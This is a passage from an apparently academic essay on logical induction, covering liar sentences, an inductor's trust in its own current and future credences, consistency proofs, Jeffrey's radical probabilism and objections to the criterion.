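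### Liar sentences and self-trust

The inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a probabilistic liar sentence λₙ that is equivalent to "the price of λₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The deductive process can eventually prove or disprove λₙ by recomputing that day's prices.

If traders could react discontinuously to prices, a trader could profit at any price of λₙ by buying one share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one when it is 50 cents or above. For example, at 49 cents λₙ is true, so the trader gains 51 cents, and at 50 cents λₙ is false, so the trader gains 50 cents.

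A continuous trader has to switch from buying to selling gradually. One such trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and changes its order steadily in between. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, so it can't profit. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. A trader with a steeper switch could gain more at the same price, and as traders with steeper switches join, the price has to move closer to 50 cents. The price can't keep returning to 48 or 52 cents, because a trader could make about 52 cents each time. The price of λₙ on day n therefore tends to 1/2, and in general the price of a liar tends to its threshold.

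Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices. They stipulate this limit, since the prices are fractions and a program can easily check whether one is below 1/2. A bookmaker who ran that check could take money from the inductor on every liar sentence. But the bookmaker could do the same at any other price, so the loss doesn't show that 1/2 was a bad choice.

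The liars also form a diagonal sequence like the one Putnam built against Carnap. By construction, once the inductor's prices have settled near the threshold, it can't price whichever of λₙ and its negation is true much above 1/2 on day n. Carnap's method did worse on its diagonal sequence than a constant forecast of 1/2, while the inductor's prices approach 1/2. All the liars priced just below 1/2 are true and all those priced at or just above it are false, but a continuous test can't separate the two groups sharply enough to exploit this.

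Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an inductor's credences about its own current credences become accurate. Suppose B costs 85 cents every day, but the sentence "today's price of B is between 80 and 90 cents" costs only 30 cents. A trader can see the price of B, buy the second sentence, and collect $1 once the deductive process has recomputed that day's prices. The second sentence's price must therefore tend to $1. If B's price hovers around 80 cents, the trader has to reduce its order near the boundary, and the inductor may remain unsure whether the price is above or below 80 cents. This resembles the slightly imprecise introspection that Christiano and his co-authors described, but a program can compute the inductor's prices.

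An inductor also learns to trust its future credences more than its present ones. Suppose it prices B at 80 cents today but expects to price it at 90 cents next year. A ticket that pays B's price next year then costs 90 cents today, even though it will be worth the same as a share of B next year. A trader can profit by buying the share and selling the ticket. The inductor's current price must therefore come to match the price it expects to set later, just as the doubter's two possible credences after the checker's verdict averaged to her original one.

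One might also want the inductor to obey van Fraassen's principle, which says that its credence in a sentence, given that the sentence's future price is x, should be x. This is reasonable for B, but it fails for a sentence equivalent to "my price next year will be below 50 cents". Given that its price next year will be 49 cents, the sentence is true, so the conditional credence should be 1, not 0.49. Given a price of exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the credence should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a slightly weaker principle. The original fails here because it conditions on an exact price. If the inductor now prices the sentence at 50 cents and is nearly certain that next year's price will be between 49 and 51 cents, its credence given that range is also about 0.5.

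### Whether the circle returns

The doubter worried about using Bayes' theorem to assess Bayes' theorem. The same worry can arise for an inductor about the theorem that no efficient trader exploits its prices (the safety theorem). If the inductor's theory proves the safety theorem, the deductive process will eventually list it, and its price will tend to 1, as B's does.

But the algorithm doesn't wait for this to happen. The safety theorem may have a price of zero on day 1 and 10 cents on day 50, but the program computes prices the same way on both days and doesn't use that price to decide whether to continue. Like the machine that threw out cards with negative results, it follows its rule without first needing a belief about that rule.

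The inductor's eventual confidence in the safety theorem is rule-circular, since it comes from the pricing method that the theorem describes. It adds no support beyond the proof, because the price would rise in the same way for any other theorem of the theory. Someone deciding whether to build an inductor should read the proof, and would learn little more by consulting a finished inductor.

The safety theorem also offers only limited reassurance, because it holds for every deductive process, even one that lists a contradiction. Once the contradiction appears, no assignment makes all the listed sentences true, so there is no way to value a trader's holdings and no trader counts as exploiting the agent. An inductor that works from an inconsistent theory is therefore safe in this sense, though its prices may be useless.

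This is why an inductor can prove the safety theorem without proving that its theory is consistent. It can't prove that the limits of its prices are coherent, because its theory would then prove its own consistency. Cieśliński and colleagues' agent can't prove (C) for the same reason.

An inductor can nevertheless become confident in its theory from experience. If the theory is consistent, then for each n the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in this theory has fewer than 10ⁿ symbols" is a theorem, since one could in principle check all the shorter proofs. A program can also write each sentence down quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, even though the check would take far longer than n days. The same holds for any computable bound in place of 10ⁿ.

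But a consistent theory of this kind can't prove the general sentence "this theory is consistent", so the inductor's credence in that sentence stays below 1 even in the limit. It then gives some credence to there being a proof of a contradiction but none to there being one of any particular length, which violates the Gaifman condition.

A method that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would become just as confident, but it would also treat inconsistent theories as consistent for a long time. If a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

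### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Jeffrey, whose rule allows for uncertain evidence, also defended a broader view he called radical probabilism. He thought a rational person could change her credences without learning anything for certain and without following a rule she had chosen beforehand. Lewis's betting argument for conditionalization doesn't refute him, because it assumes that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. An agent who doesn't yet know what she will conclude from a surprising proof may have no plan for the bookmaker to bet against.

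This seems to help people more than machines, because a machine follows a program, and anyone who reads the program could presumably predict its updates. Logical induction provides an answer, because someone can know a program without knowing its output. To use Lewis's strategy against an inductor, a trader would have to work out the next day's prices in advance.

No efficient trader can compute an inductor's prices in general. If one could, it could calculate the price of λₙ before placing its order and then buy or sell exactly one share. The order wouldn't depend on the posted price, so it would be continuous in that price, and the trader would profit from every liar sentence. An inductor therefore has to be slower than the traders it resists, which also prevents them from predicting its prices.

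One can always redescribe a change of credence as conditionalizing on something. When B's price rose from 0.45 on day 60 to 0.83 on day 100, its odds rose from about 0.8 to about 4.9, as if the inductor had conditionalized on evidence about six times as likely under B as under not-B. But the algorithm found 0.83 by balancing the traders' orders, not by calculating it from such evidence. The factor of six comes from comparing the two prices afterwards.

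Radical probabilism permits almost any single change in credence, but restricts how credences behave over time. In a version based on logical induction, credences must converge, and they must not drift in a direction the agent already expects. The Bayesian who was certain that a fair coin had a bias of 1/3 or 2/3 violates the convergence requirement because her credence swings forever, even though she always updates by conditionalization.

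The doubter may therefore raise her credence in B after an hour's thought without identifying anything she learned. Jeffrey's view doesn't determine how far she should raise it. An inductor's algorithm does compute a number, but a person can't run the algorithm.

### Objections

Logical induction guarantees nothing about credences on any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor after we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first trillion days. The criterion therefore doesn't favour the doubter's credence of 0.95 today over a credence of 0, even if she finished reading the proof this morning. Similarly, a trader that turned $1 into $1 billion and then stopped winning wouldn't count as exploiting the agent.

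Defenders can reply that the criterion still rules out some methods that look fine in the limit. Suppose an agent gave every sentence a credence of 0 until its proof appeared and then switched to 1. Its credence in each theorem would tend to 1, but it would never anticipate a proof, and a trader that bought sentences from a reliable list of identities would exploit it. This is an advantage over requiring only that credences be right eventually, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the theory puts no general bound on how long an inductor takes to learn a pattern. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about credences that a program can reach only in the limit also applies here.

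Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that it uses its resources inefficiently. They note that considering only faster traders, such as those whose running time grows no faster than n², would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. The argument from the liars suggests a limit to this speedup, since traders that could compute the agent's prices could exploit it. A more efficient agent would therefore be protected only against a weaker class of traders.

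More powerful traders can still exploit an inductor. A program that computed distant digits of π before the inductor did could bet on the right digit at 10 cents every time. That seems acceptable, since a person isn't irrational just because someone with a faster computer can beat her at a guessing game. But how much reasoning the standard requires then depends on which traders count as efficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definition of efficiency partly because it was mathematically convenient.

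Some readers may also object that an inductor may become certain of every instance of a true but unprovable generalisation about numbers and still give the generalisation a limiting credence below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this because no computable method can both have credences that are coherent in the limit and become certain of every generalisation whose instances are all true. This problem doesn't arise for B, because K proves B.

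Finally, the algorithm assigns probabilities to more and more sentences each day and relies on the deductive process to settle them, whether or not anyone needs the answers. The doubter has an advantage because, unlike the algorithm, she can choose what to think about. If someone offers her a bet on B, she can put everything else aside and read a two-line proof.
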